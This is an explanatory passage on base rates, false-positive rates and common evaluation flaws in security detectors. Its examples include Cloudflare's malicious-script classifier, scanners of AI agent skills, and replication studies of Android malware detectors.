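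Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and that his definition of an "event" was somewhat arbitrary. His argument holds for other plausible values, although the false-positive rate a site needs would change. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, took this problem as given and proposed "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to signals, because acting on every one is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless.

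Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field had largely forgotten Axelsson's warning. He estimated that false-positive rates had improved by a factor of ten at best in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. His example was a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of packets, a rate taken from a published study, would raise about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need 36,892 analysts on every shift.

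No organisation would work like this, because software can group packets from the same connection and remove duplicate alarms before a person sees them. Erbacher calls for research on such methods. In a survey he cites, 37% of security executives at large companies received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. The staffing figure is therefore as much an argument against treating each packet as a separate alarm as an argument about error rates.

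In a review of terminology, Erbacher found that some papers used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of benign items flagged, others the share of alarms that are false, and others the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the million-file example, these would be 1%, 91% and 1%. He also rejects accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because it gives passing a harmless item the same weight as catching an attack. The detector in the example is 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

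### Cloudflare's 98% precision

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, runs a classifier that looks for malicious JavaScript on its customers' pages, such as code that steals card numbers at a checkout. In *How Cloudflare’s client-side security made the npm supply chain attack a non-event* (Cloudflare, 24 October 2025), Anant, Cejuela and colleagues reported that the system assesses 3.5 billion scripts a day, or about 40,000 a second, and classifies less than 0.3% of them as malicious. They gave its precision as 98% and its recall as 90%, and expected about two false positives a second.

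They did not give a false-positive rate, but these figures imply one:

1. If the classifier flags 0.3% of 40,000 scripts, it flags 120 a second.
2. At 98% precision, 2.4 of those are benign and 117.6 are malicious.
3. If 117.6 is 90% of the malicious scripts, there are about 131 of them a second, a base rate of 0.33%.
4. The remaining 39,869 scripts are benign. Flagging 2.4 of them is a false-positive rate of 0.006%, or about one in 16,600.

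That rate would be extremely low, but it would still produce about 207,000 false alarms a day. The estimate depends on the second step, which applies a precision measured on a test set to live traffic. This is valid only if malicious scripts are about as common in the test set as in the traffic, and if the classifier wrongly flags benign scripts at the same rate in both.

Anant and colleagues do not give the test set's share of malicious scripts. An earlier Cloudflare post, *How we train AI to uncover malicious JavaScript intent* (2025), said that scripts for stealing card details made up about 6% of its dataset. If, for illustration, 6% of the later test set was malicious, the odds that a script was malicious would be 6 to 94 before an alarm and, at 98% precision, 49 to 1 after it. The likelihood ratio would be about 768, and with 90% recall the false-positive rate would be 0.12%, roughly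 twenty times the rate in the fourth step. In live traffic, about 47 of the 120 scripts flagged each second would be benign, and precision would be 61%.

Cloudflare's other publications also suggest that 98% is too high for live traffic. In the earlier post, the company reported nearly 99% precision on its test set but warned that real websites contain many more kinds of benign script. An early version of the model had flagged about 3,000 scripts in a large unlabelled collection. After removing near-duplicates, staff reviewed 196 of them and found three malicious scripts and one they could not classify. This result is not an estimate of the finished product's precision, because it came from an early model and a sample without near-duplicates.

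A third post, Cloudflare (2026), says that the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.3% of the traffic it analyses. At 3.5 billion scripts a day, 0.3% would be about 10.5 million false alarms, some fifty times the number implied by the October figures. If the classifier flagged 0.3% of scripts in total and wrongly flagged nearly 0.3%, almost all of its detections would be false. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because both are upper limits and Cloudflare may have changed the model or its threshold between the posts. However, the later post also says that because real attacks are rare, a detection is more likely to be a false positive.

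These figures count every appearance of a script, and many websites load the same ones. In the earlier post, Cloudflare said it had already seen more than 99.9% of the scripts reported to it at any moment. It reuses the old score for those, so the model runs fewer than ten times a minute. Two false alarms a second would be 120 a minute, so most would have to repeat earlier mistakes. A single error on a popular script can cause thousands of alarms, but an analyst may need to correct it only once.

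### Estimating an unknown base rate

A company that deploys a detector knows what share of items it flags, but usually not what share are malicious. If the company also knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards. The share flagged is the sum of true and false alarms:

share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimate when malicious items are rare. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 agent skills and reported that 5.2% had serious patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". They had checked their scanner against manual labels, but those labels covered vulnerabilities of all kinds, including careless programming, so its error rates for malice are unknown. If it flagged 90% of malicious skills and 5%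 of benign ones, the base rate would be (5.2 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 0.24%, and more than 95% of the flagged skills would be benign.

However, the estimate is so sensitive to the false-positive rate that an error of half a percentage point can make it meaningless. If the rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimated base rate would be 0.82%. If it were 5.5%, the estimate would be −0.36%, which is impossible.

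More careful testing helps only up to a point. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require testing about 180,000 benign skills, nearly six times as many as the study scanned. Even if the rate were exactly 5%, chance could move the share of false alarms among 31,132 skills by about 0.24 points in either direction, which is more than the 0.2-point difference the whole estimate depends on.

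Sophos deals with this uncertainty by simulation. Its introductory example is a disease test with a 95% detection rate and a 3% false-positive rate, which gives 2,029 positive results in 35,000 people. The program picks an infection rate, simulates the tests, and keeps the rate if the number of positives is close to 2,029. After many repetitions, the kept rates cluster around 3.04%, which is also the formula's value, but anything from 2.74% to 3.36% is plausible. At an infection rate of 3.04%, slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong.

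For malware, Sophos also had to treat the detector's error rates as uncertain. It estimated them from files it had already labelled in its customer data, and the simulation drew a different pair of rates on each run. This gave the median prevalence of 0.4% mentioned above, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 0.6%. Across that interval, the precision of a detector with a 99% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would range from 37% to 86%.

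Experts can avoid the subtraction by reviewing a random sample of flagged items. If a quarter are malicious, multiplying the share of items flagged by a quarter and dividing by the true-positive rate gives the base rate. The least certain part is then the number of malicious items missed. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during a 60-second test and two reviewers agreed. When they examined 413 suspicious skills that had not been confirmed, they found that about 2% were attacks the test had missed and 93% contained "dormant triggers" that had not activated. The researchers call their base rate of 0.16% a lower bound. It would be about 4% if every skill with a dormant trigger were malicious.

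### When a second detector helps

Even a mostly false set of alarms is useful, because malicious items are much more common in it than in the original collection. A second detector run on the flagged items can take advantage of this higher base rate. Suppose it catches 90% of malicious files and flags 1% of benign ones. The next table shows the effect of adding it to the detector in the million-file example.

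| Rule | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 891 | 100 | 89.9% |
| Both must flag, half of the first detector's false alarms shared | 891 | 4,995 | 15.1% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 999 | 19,880 | 4.8% |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. When both flag a file, the odds that it is malicious rise from 1 to 999, multiplied by 99 for the first detector and 90 for the second, to about 9 to 1. But requiring both to flag a file means missing 109 malicious files, compared with ten for the first detector alone.

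Independence means that a benign file flagged by the first detector is no more likely than any other benign file to be flagged by the second. In practice it often is more likely. Both may flag a packed installer with no signature, and two classifiers trained on the same antivirus votes may have learned the same mistakes. If the second detector flags half of the first one's false alarms, its likelihood ratio on files the first has flagged is only 90% / 50%, or 1.8. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the second detector could still flag just 1% of benign files overall. A copy of the first detector would have a ratio of 1 and add no information.

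A second stage is more likely to help if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Liu, Chen and colleagues first used written rules and a language model to search the text and code of the 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Reviewers confirmed the 157 malicious skills from among those 762. If only those 157 are counted as malicious, the odds that a skill was malicious rose from 1:626 to 1:26 after the first stage and 1:4 after the second.

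The researchers also tested the two automated stages together on 300 skills, half of them malicious, and measured 99.6% precision. In a balanced test, the odds after an alarm equal the likelihood ratio, which here is 249. When the odds that a skill is malicious start at 1 to 626, that ratio gives a precision of about 28%. The actual precision was 21%, or 157 of 762 flagged skills. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools, such as credential managers and security-testing programs, that triggered alarms in both stages because they do many of the things malware does.

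Cloudflare has added a large language model as a second stage, which reads only the scripts that the classifier flags and can overrule the classifier. Cloudflare reports that this reduced false positives from about 0.3% to 0.1% of all traffic, and from 1.39% to 0.007% of distinct scripts. The reduction is much larger for distinct scripts, so the remaining mistakes must be mostly in scripts that appear very often. If the language model overruled no correct detections, it would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by about 3 when counting traffic, or about 200 when counting distinct scripts. Cloudflare does not report how many correct detections the model overrules, but it keeps every flagged script so that staff can check.

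Ruling out some false alarms may require evidence from outside the code. According to Anant and colleagues, scripts that track users heavily often share several behaviours with malicious ones, and the only reliable way to tell them apart is to assess the domains they connect to. A second classifier that analysed the same code would probably misclassify the same scripts.

Combining detectors can also lower precision, most obviously when an alarm from any one of them is enough to flag a file. In the last row of the table, the combination catches nine more malicious files but raises nearly 10,000 more false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar effect in detectors of AI-generated images. When one image in 100 was synthetic, one detector had a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several had 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. In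 *MalTool* (2026), a study of tools for AI agents, two researchers inspected 200 real-world tools that a combined scanner had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious in any of them.

Agreement between scanners is also weak evidence of malice if they look for different things. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) discusses a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 versions of agent skills. The scanners' outputs did not measure the same thing. A skill that requests broad access to the user's machine may be risky without being malicious. If two scanners flag it for that request, their agreement confirms that the skill has broad access but adds little to the odds that its author meant harm.

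## How error rates are measured, and how tests mislead

The calculations above assumed a detector's error rates. Testers usually measure these rates by training a model on part of a labelled collection of files and counting its mistakes on the rest, the test set. The measured rates can depend as much on how the testers chose the files and the threshold as on the detector.

### How many benign files a low rate requires

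A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign files could still have a false-positive rate well above zero. A detector that wrongly flags one benign file in 1,000 on average would have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in the same test.

If the true rate is p and errors on different files are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n files is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject satisfies:

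(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3.0, so the upper limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign files could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 99% of malicious files, its precision could then be anywhere from 25% to 100%. For a test on 270 benign agent skills with no false alarms, the upper limit is about 1.1%. To support a claim of fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 benign files, a tester needs about 300,000 benign files with no false alarms, or about 474,000 with one.

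Measuring an error rate takes more files than showing that it is below a limit, because the tester needs enough errors to count. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) suggests multiplying the size of the test set by the target rate and distrusting the measured rate if the product is below 100. A count of 100 errors typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, or 10%, while a count of 10 varies by about 3, or 30%. If only benign files count towards the size, a rate of 0.1% needs 100,000 of them and a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs ten million.

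Few public datasets are that large. Nguyen and colleagues used the two biggest they could find for Windows malware. The test set of EMBER2018, a harder successor to the original EMBER, has 100,000 benign files, and the test set from the security company Sophos has 2.8 million. At its strictest setting, their neural network raised 12 false alarms on the benign Sophos files, a false-positive rate of about 0.0004%. A true rate anywhere from 0.0002% to 0.0007% could easily have produced that count.

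These calculations assume that errors are independent. If 300,000 benign files consisted of 30 versions of each of 10,000 programs, the detector would probably treat most versions of a program alike, and the test might be little more informative than one with 10,000 files. The files also have to resemble those the detector will scan. Testing it on a million programs from download sites would not show how often it flags software that companies write for their own use.

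### Choosing the threshold before the test

Researchers often report a detection rate by choosing the threshold that flags exactly 0.1% of the benign files in the test set, then giving the share of malware caught at that threshold. Because they used the test labels to choose it, the test cannot show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept the false-positive rate at 0.1%. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, before its customers' files arrive.

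According to Nguyen and colleagues, every earlier malware study they knew of either made the mistake of choosing its threshold on the test data or did not explain how it chose the threshold. This included the results published with both of the datasets they used. Nguyen and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate validation data and applied them unchanged to the test set. To leave a margin, they aimed for 90% of the maximum false-positive rate they would allow.

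| Model and test set | Permitted false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER2018 | 1% | 1.8% | 88% |
| Decision trees, EMBER2018 | 0.1% | 0.155% | 70% |
| Decision trees, EMBER2018 | 0.01% | 0.008% | 49% |
| Decision trees, Sophos | 0.1% | 0.149% | 53% |
| Neural network, Sophos | 0.1% | 0.097% | 94% |

In the first row, the trees' false-positive rate was twice the 0.9% the researchers had aimed for. Chance cannot explain this, since it would typically move a 1% rate on 100,000 files by only about 0.03 percentage points. A more likely reason is that all the test files first appeared after the training files, which also supplied the validation data. A correctly chosen threshold can therefore still miss its target, and its false-positive rate can drift further in use, but testing on newer files at least reveals the problem.

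For some models, the share of malware caught at a given false-positive rate also differed by more than 30%, in relative terms, between the two methods. The error was smallest for the neural network on the Sophos data, which had 2.5 million validation files, and it grew when the researchers discarded most of those files.

Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a score that subtracts a penalty from the true-positive rate (TPR) when the actual false-positive rate (FPR) exceeds the permitted rate, T:

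C = TPR − max(FPR − T, 0) / T

For the trees in the first row, C is 0.88 − 0.80, or about 0.08. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and a company with spare analysts might prefer a milder one. But a ranking by detection rate alone would favour whichever model exceeded the limit by the most.

### What the AUC leaves out

Most of the thresholds that the AUC covers are useless in practice. False-positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the ROC curve's width, so a model that caught no malware there could still score an AUC of 0.999 if it caught all malware at higher false-positive rates.

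Nguyen and colleagues compared two malware detectors on EMBER2018. One was a version of logistic regression that checked files for 94,225 short byte sequences, and the other was a version of MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. The regression model had the higher AUC, 0.982 against 0.975, and caught slightly more malware at a permitted false-positive rate of 1%, 78% against 76%. At a permitted rate of 0.1%, MalConv still caught 50%, but the regression model's threshold had to be so high that it flagged nothing.

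The AUC is a reasonable measure for some jobs, such as ranking files for analysts who can examine only a fixed number each day and may want the most suspicious ones first. But it is a poor guide to a product that blocks files automatically and can tolerate very few mistakes.

### Future data in the training set

Many researchers use ten-fold cross-validation. They split a collection at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. This uses every item for both training and testing, but it lets the model learn from items newer than some of the test items.

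Suppose researchers have a year's worth of malicious apps, and 400 of the 500 from December belong to a family that first appeared that month. Their detector catches 90% of apps from families in its training data and 20% of the others. In ten-fold cross-validation, the training data for each fold includes about 360 of the 400 new apps, so the detector catches about 450 of the 500 December apps, or 90%. If the researchers train on January to November and test on December, it catches 90 of the 100 apps from older families but only 80 of the 400 from the new one. Its true-positive rate is then 34%, which is what customers would have experienced.

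Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set out three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each period of the test, the malicious and benign items must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious items in the test set must be close to the share in real use.

The second constraint matters because researchers often collect malware and benign apps from different places. If the malware is several years older than the benign apps, a model can separate the two by checking for Android functions that Google introduced in between, and so learn to tell an app's age rather than whether it is malicious.

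The third constraint follows from the arithmetic of base rates. Most Android studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in the earlier example of 200 items, 20 of them malicious, had a precision of 67% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 was 77%. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign items, the same error rates would give a precision of 95% and an F1 of 92%.

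Kan and colleagues measured how the dates and class mix of the data affect a detector's score, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. About 10% were malicious, a share based on estimates of 6% to 16% for the Android market. The detector Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. A time-ordered test in which 90% of both the training and test apps were malicious hid much of this decline, giving an F1 of 0.80. Unrealistic tests can also lower the score, as when the malicious and benign apps came from different periods and Drebin's F1 was 0.30.

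A single score for four years hides when the detector got worse, so Kan and colleagues calculate the score for each month and then take the "area under time", or AUT. If P₁ to P_N are the scores for N consecutive months, then:

AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (P_(N−1) + P_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the line that joins a detector's monthly scores. For scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the midpoints between consecutive months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, so the AUT is (0.75 + 0.55 + 0.45) / 3, or about 0.58. A detector that scored 1 every month would have an AUT of 1.

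Over the 48 months, Drebin's AUT for F1 was 0.50, and that of DeepDrebin, a neural network that used the same features, was 0.49. Because AUT is an average, a detector that declines steadily can have the same value as one that fails suddenly, so Kan and colleagues also calculate it over shorter windows. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The length of the test can also change which detector looks better. A shorter study from the same project, published in 2019, had found that the neural network aged better. In the longer test, the network had a small lead in the second year but lost it afterwards.

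Only the test data needs a realistic class mix, and engineers can train on whatever mix works best. When Kan and colleagues raised the malicious share of Drebin's training data from 10% to 95%, the detector's average recall over the four years rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but its precision fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Lowering a detector's threshold also trades precision for recall.

### Ten faults in thirty papers

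Faulty tests are common even in highly regarded research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from a decade of leading security conferences for ten faults and found at least three in every paper. The next table uses figures from a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024).

| Fault | What goes wrong | Papers where it was clearly present |
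|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers neither test in realistic conditions nor discuss the limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The reported figures hide errors that matter in use | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns accidental differences between the classes | 20% |
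| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the model with simpler or older methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | The labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare attacks are when they interpret results | 10% |

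These figures include only clear cases. Counting papers where a fault was partly present raises sampling bias to 90% and data snooping to 73%.

Data snooping can be hard to notice. It includes testing on items older than those in the training set, using the test set to choose features, and cleaning the data with statistics that include the test set. Arp and colleagues often found that researchers had calculated word weights from the whole collection before dividing it into training and test sets. A similar mistake with an Android detector would be to select the 1,000 most informative features using data from all years. A server address that first appeared in malware from the test period could then be selected, even though no one could have known about it during training. Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data as early as possible and not using them until the final evaluation.

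They also warn researchers not to remove items with uncertain labels from the test set, but even careful studies do this. Kan and colleagues excluded apps flagged by one to three antivirus engines, about 9% of their source collection. LAMDA and EMBER2024 also leave out files with so few detections. These files are probably harder to classify than average, so tests without them are likely to overestimate performance. But a tester who keeps them has no reliable way to decide which verdicts on them are right.

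The survey measures how common the faults are, but not how much each one changed a paper's results. A paper with a minor sampling bias could still reach the right conclusion. Researchers also cannot avoid every fault by being more careful. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, a commentary on the survey, Biggio (2024) argues that collecting large amounts of representative data may be impossible, because software changes quickly and attackers keep trying to evade detectors.

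### Six Android detectors on thirteen years of apps

In their replication study *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) examined how much of the reported performance remains after correcting the known faults. They first reviewed 158 papers that each proposed a learned detector for Android malware. Such papers typically report an F1 of about 95%. Only 27 of the detectors had public code. Two of these had to run each app, which was impractical because most of the servers that the old malware contacted no longer worked. Of the other 25, 15 did not run without major repairs.

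They chose six of the working tools. Drebin and RevealDroid each use a list of features, and RevealDroid's are mostly counts of function calls. MamaDroid and MalScan analyse which functions call which others. InterpretDL turns an app's bytes into a greyscale image and classifies the image, and DetectBERT uses a language model to turn the app's code into numbers.

The main dataset contained 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, half malicious and half benign. All came from Google Play, so the model could not separate the classes by source. Tegegn and Rubin kept only the latest version of each app. They fetched new VirusTotal results in January 2025 and labelled an app benign if it had no malicious votes and malicious if it had at least five. A second dataset combined 35,754 malicious apps from VirusShare, a malware repository, with the same number of benign apps from the main dataset.

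Each tool was trained on two years of apps and tested on the next two, and the window was then moved forward a year at a time. This gave ten splits for the Google Play apps and eight for the VirusShare set. The next table shows the tools' average results on the Google Play splits, with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps.

| Training years | Test years | F1 | Recall, first test year | Recall, second test year |
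|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013–2014 | 65.1% | 68.2% | 52.7% |
| 2012–2013 | 2014–2015 | 70.6% | 73.7% | 52.7% |
| 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 | 75.0% | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | 65.5% | 74.9% | 31.1% |
| 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 85.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 88.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 77.3% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 79.0% | 78.4% | 63.1% |
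| 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 87.8% |

The average F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across splits, although every split came from the same source and followed the same rules. Lack of training data does not explain the low scores, because the tools trained on 2014–2015 had the most examples (34,620) and the lowest recall. In most splits, scores varied much less between tools than they did between periods. Each tool also beat the others on some measure in at least one split, so a researcher could make almost any of them look like the best by testing on only one period.

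Average recall fell from 80.3% in the first test year to 67.4% in the second, while the share of benign apps that the tools classified correctly fell only from 92.4% to 90.0%. Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the tools tend to call an app benign when it does not resemble their training data. Such a detector can get worse without an obvious rise in complaints, since users notice false alarms more readily than missed malware.

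On the VirusShare set, recall fell only from 86.0% to 83.8%. This apparent stability probably comes from a flaw in the data. The malicious apps averaged 7.3 megabytes and the benign ones 17.5, so a model could partly separate the classes by size. Tegegn and Rubin tested size alone and found an average precision of 72.3% on the VirusShare set and 51.6% on the Google Play apps. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and random guesses score about 50% on a balanced set. Differences between two sources do not disappear as malware changes, so a detector that relies on them can seem to stay accurate over time.

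### Ten benign apps for every malicious one would still be too few

Tegegn and Rubin also removed malicious apps from each test set until 90% of the apps were benign. F1 fell by an average of 19.7 percentage points on both datasets. On the Google Play apps, the fall ranged from 11.5 points for MamaDroid to 26.0 for RevealDroid. The researchers removed malicious apps at random, so recall did not change and the whole fall came from lower precision.

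Across the Google Play splits, the tools caught an average of 73.9% of malicious apps and wrongly flagged 8.9% of benign ones. Those rates give a precision of 89% on a balanced test set and 48% when 10% of apps are malicious. Even 10% may be too high for Google Play, where Tegegn and Rubin note that fewer than 1% of 2.5 million apps turned out to be malicious. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 8%.

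A false-positive rate of 8.9% is also far too high for most products. On a phone with 41 apps, the number the Drebin study used, it would mean three or four false alarms. The F1 scores therefore measure the tools at settings few companies would choose. They do not show how much malware the tools would catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or whether the tools would still rank in the same order.

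The tools also tended to make the same mistakes. In the 2014–2015 split, Tegegn and Rubin found that Drebin and RevealDroid both misclassified 72.9% of the apps that at least one of them got wrong. Every pair of tools shared a large proportion of their errors, even when the two analysed apps in quite different ways. Combining the tools would therefore correct few of their errors, at least in this split, which was among the hardest.

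### A classifier that reads only package names

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in a dataset but has no causal link to malice, such as app size in the VirusShare set. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive classifier called SIM to test how well a model could classify apps without any information about their behaviour. Android developers group their code under package names, so a class called App.OrderBuzz.Cache belongs to the package App.OrderBuzz. SIM records which of the 1,000 most informative package names an app contains, but nothing about the code inside those packages, and a support vector machine weights the names.

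Its F1 averaged only about 5% lower than that of Drebin, the best of the six tools. It beat all six on the Google Play apps from the 2018–2019 split. But a developer could rename every package without changing what the app does.

SIM's results show that a high F1, even on carefully cleaned data, is not evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour. Small differences between published detectors are also hard to interpret, since a classifier with no information about behaviour can score almost as well. Tegegn and Rubin suggest including naive classifiers in future comparisons. The gap between a detector's score and a naive classifier's would be more informative than the detector's score alone.

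The results do not show that the six tools use the same shortcut, because two models can classify the same apps correctly for different reasons. Drebin has access to some of the same information, since its features include the names of app components, which often contain package names. MamaDroid and InterpretDL use quite different descriptions of an app. A more direct test would be to rename the packages and check whether each tool's classifications changed.

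Package names can be a useful clue to an app's origin. Criminals reuse code, and apps built from the same malicious kit may contain the same unusual name. Legitimate apps often share well-known libraries for payments or advertising. Arp and colleagues point out that whether a correlation is spurious can depend on the purpose, so researchers should state in advance what they want a model to learn. Package names might help a model recognise known malware families, but they would reveal little about a new family or one whose developers had changed the names.

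The way Tegegn and Rubin built their datasets leaves some questions open. They kept one app per package name, which may have removed malware that criminals made by modifying a legitimate app without changing its name. They also excluded apps with one to four antivirus votes, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. The study did not include commercial products or tools that observe apps as they run, and its data end in 2023 because the source had fewer than 100 usable malicious apps for each later year.

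## How deployed code differs from training code

Tests on apps newer than the training data show that a detector's error rates change in use. In Tegegn and Rubin's study, average recall fell from 80% in the first test year to 67% in the second. Such results do not show which part of the data changed, although that determines which errors increase and whether a new threshold would help.

### Three changes in the data

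Write x for an item's features and y for its label, malicious or benign. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability that a random item has those features and that label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) describes the mix of code, P(y) gives the base rate, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given a set of features. All three can change between training and deployment.

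A change in the mix of programs can change a detector's true-positive rate even if P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of password stealers and 40% of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. If stealers make up 90% of the malware and ransomware the rest, the true-positive rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. If ransomware grows to 60% of the malware, the rate falls to 62%, although the detector still catches the same share of each type. A new mix of benign programs can raise or lower the false-positive rate in the same way.

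If only the base rate of malicious code changes, a scanner's false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but its precision changes. Malicious skills were over a hundred times as common on ClawHub as on the two community registries of agent skills, so a scanner with the same error rates on all three would have higher precision on ClawHub. Skills from different registries may also differ in ways that change the scanner's error rates.

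A feature can also indicate malware in the training data but not on real machines. Kaya and colleagues found a file name associated with Spotify in the records of 3% of the programs that one commercial sandbox had run. All of those programs were malware, but none of the programs with that file name on real machines were malware. A model trained on the sandbox's records might flag harmless programs because of the file name, raising the false-positive rate. It might also miss malware that it had recognised only by the file name, lowering the true-positive rate.

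The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why some of these changes are easier to repair than others:

odds that an item is malicious = [P(x | malicious) / P(x | benign)] × base odds

A change in the base rate multiplies every item's odds of being malicious by the same factor, so the ranking of items stays the same and engineers who know the new rate can correct the scores. Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign items, and its scores are accurate probabilities. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. Where one item in 1,000 is malicious, the odds for the same item are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

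If a feature's meaning changes, the ratio in brackets changes, and the model ranks some programs wrongly, which adjusting the threshold can't fix. If only the mix of programs changes, a perfect estimate of P(y | x) would still be right, but a real model may have been trained on too few examples of the newly common programs to estimate it well.

### From sandboxes to real machines

Moving a detector from the laboratory to users' machines can bring several of these changes at once. Kaya and colleagues measured the effect in a study posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They tested three published designs for classifying programs by their behaviour. When trained and tested on sandbox traces, all three had caught about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

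The researchers' endpoint data came from an antivirus company's customers in more than 100 countries, who ran the programs during their normal work between January and July 2018. It contained about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The company's earlier checks had not determined whether these programs were malicious, so the malicious ones had caused real infections. For comparison, the researchers collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained only on programs that first appeared before April 2018 and tested on later ones.

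Some programs had hundreds of endpoint traces. To give each program equal weight, the researchers picked one trace at random from each program's first day, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results. The next table gives the figures for the best of the three designs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox | The same sandbox | 93% to 95% |
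| A sandbox | The other sandbox | 49% to 70% |
| A sandbox | Real machines | About 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | About 49% |

A detector guessing at random would catch 1%. The AUC fell less, from 99% in a sandbox to 78% on real machines for a model trained in a sandbox and 88% for one trained on real machines.

The researchers reset the threshold on each test set so that it flagged exactly 1% of the benign programs, so the whole loss appears as missed malware. A company that kept the threshold it had set in the sandbox might also have seen a different false-positive rate. Because the researchers had only about 400 malicious programs to test on, they also chose the best model settings using the test data. A deployed model might therefore do somewhat worse than these figures.

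The behavioural classifier receives only what the earlier stages miss, so a recall of 17% does not mean that a customer's antivirus product misses 83% of malware. If the earlier stages catch 95% of malware, a classifier with 17% recall raises the total to 95.9%, and one with 49% recall raises it to 97.5%. With the 95% recall from the sandbox tests, the total would have been 99.8%. This gap in recall therefore matters most for malware that the earlier stages miss.

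### The hard cases that earlier stages leave

Much of the loss comes from the mix of programs. Kaya and colleagues found that "generic" malware, which their labelling tool could not assign to any family, made up 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox test and 23.8% in the endpoint test. On sandbox traces, a detector caught 95.6% of the malware with a known family but only 38.4% of the generic malware. Weighting those two rates by the shares gives:

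- with the sandbox mix, 0.952 × 95.6% + 0.048 × 38.4% = 92.9%
- with the endpoint mix, 0.762 × 95.6% + 0.238 × 38.4% = 82.0%

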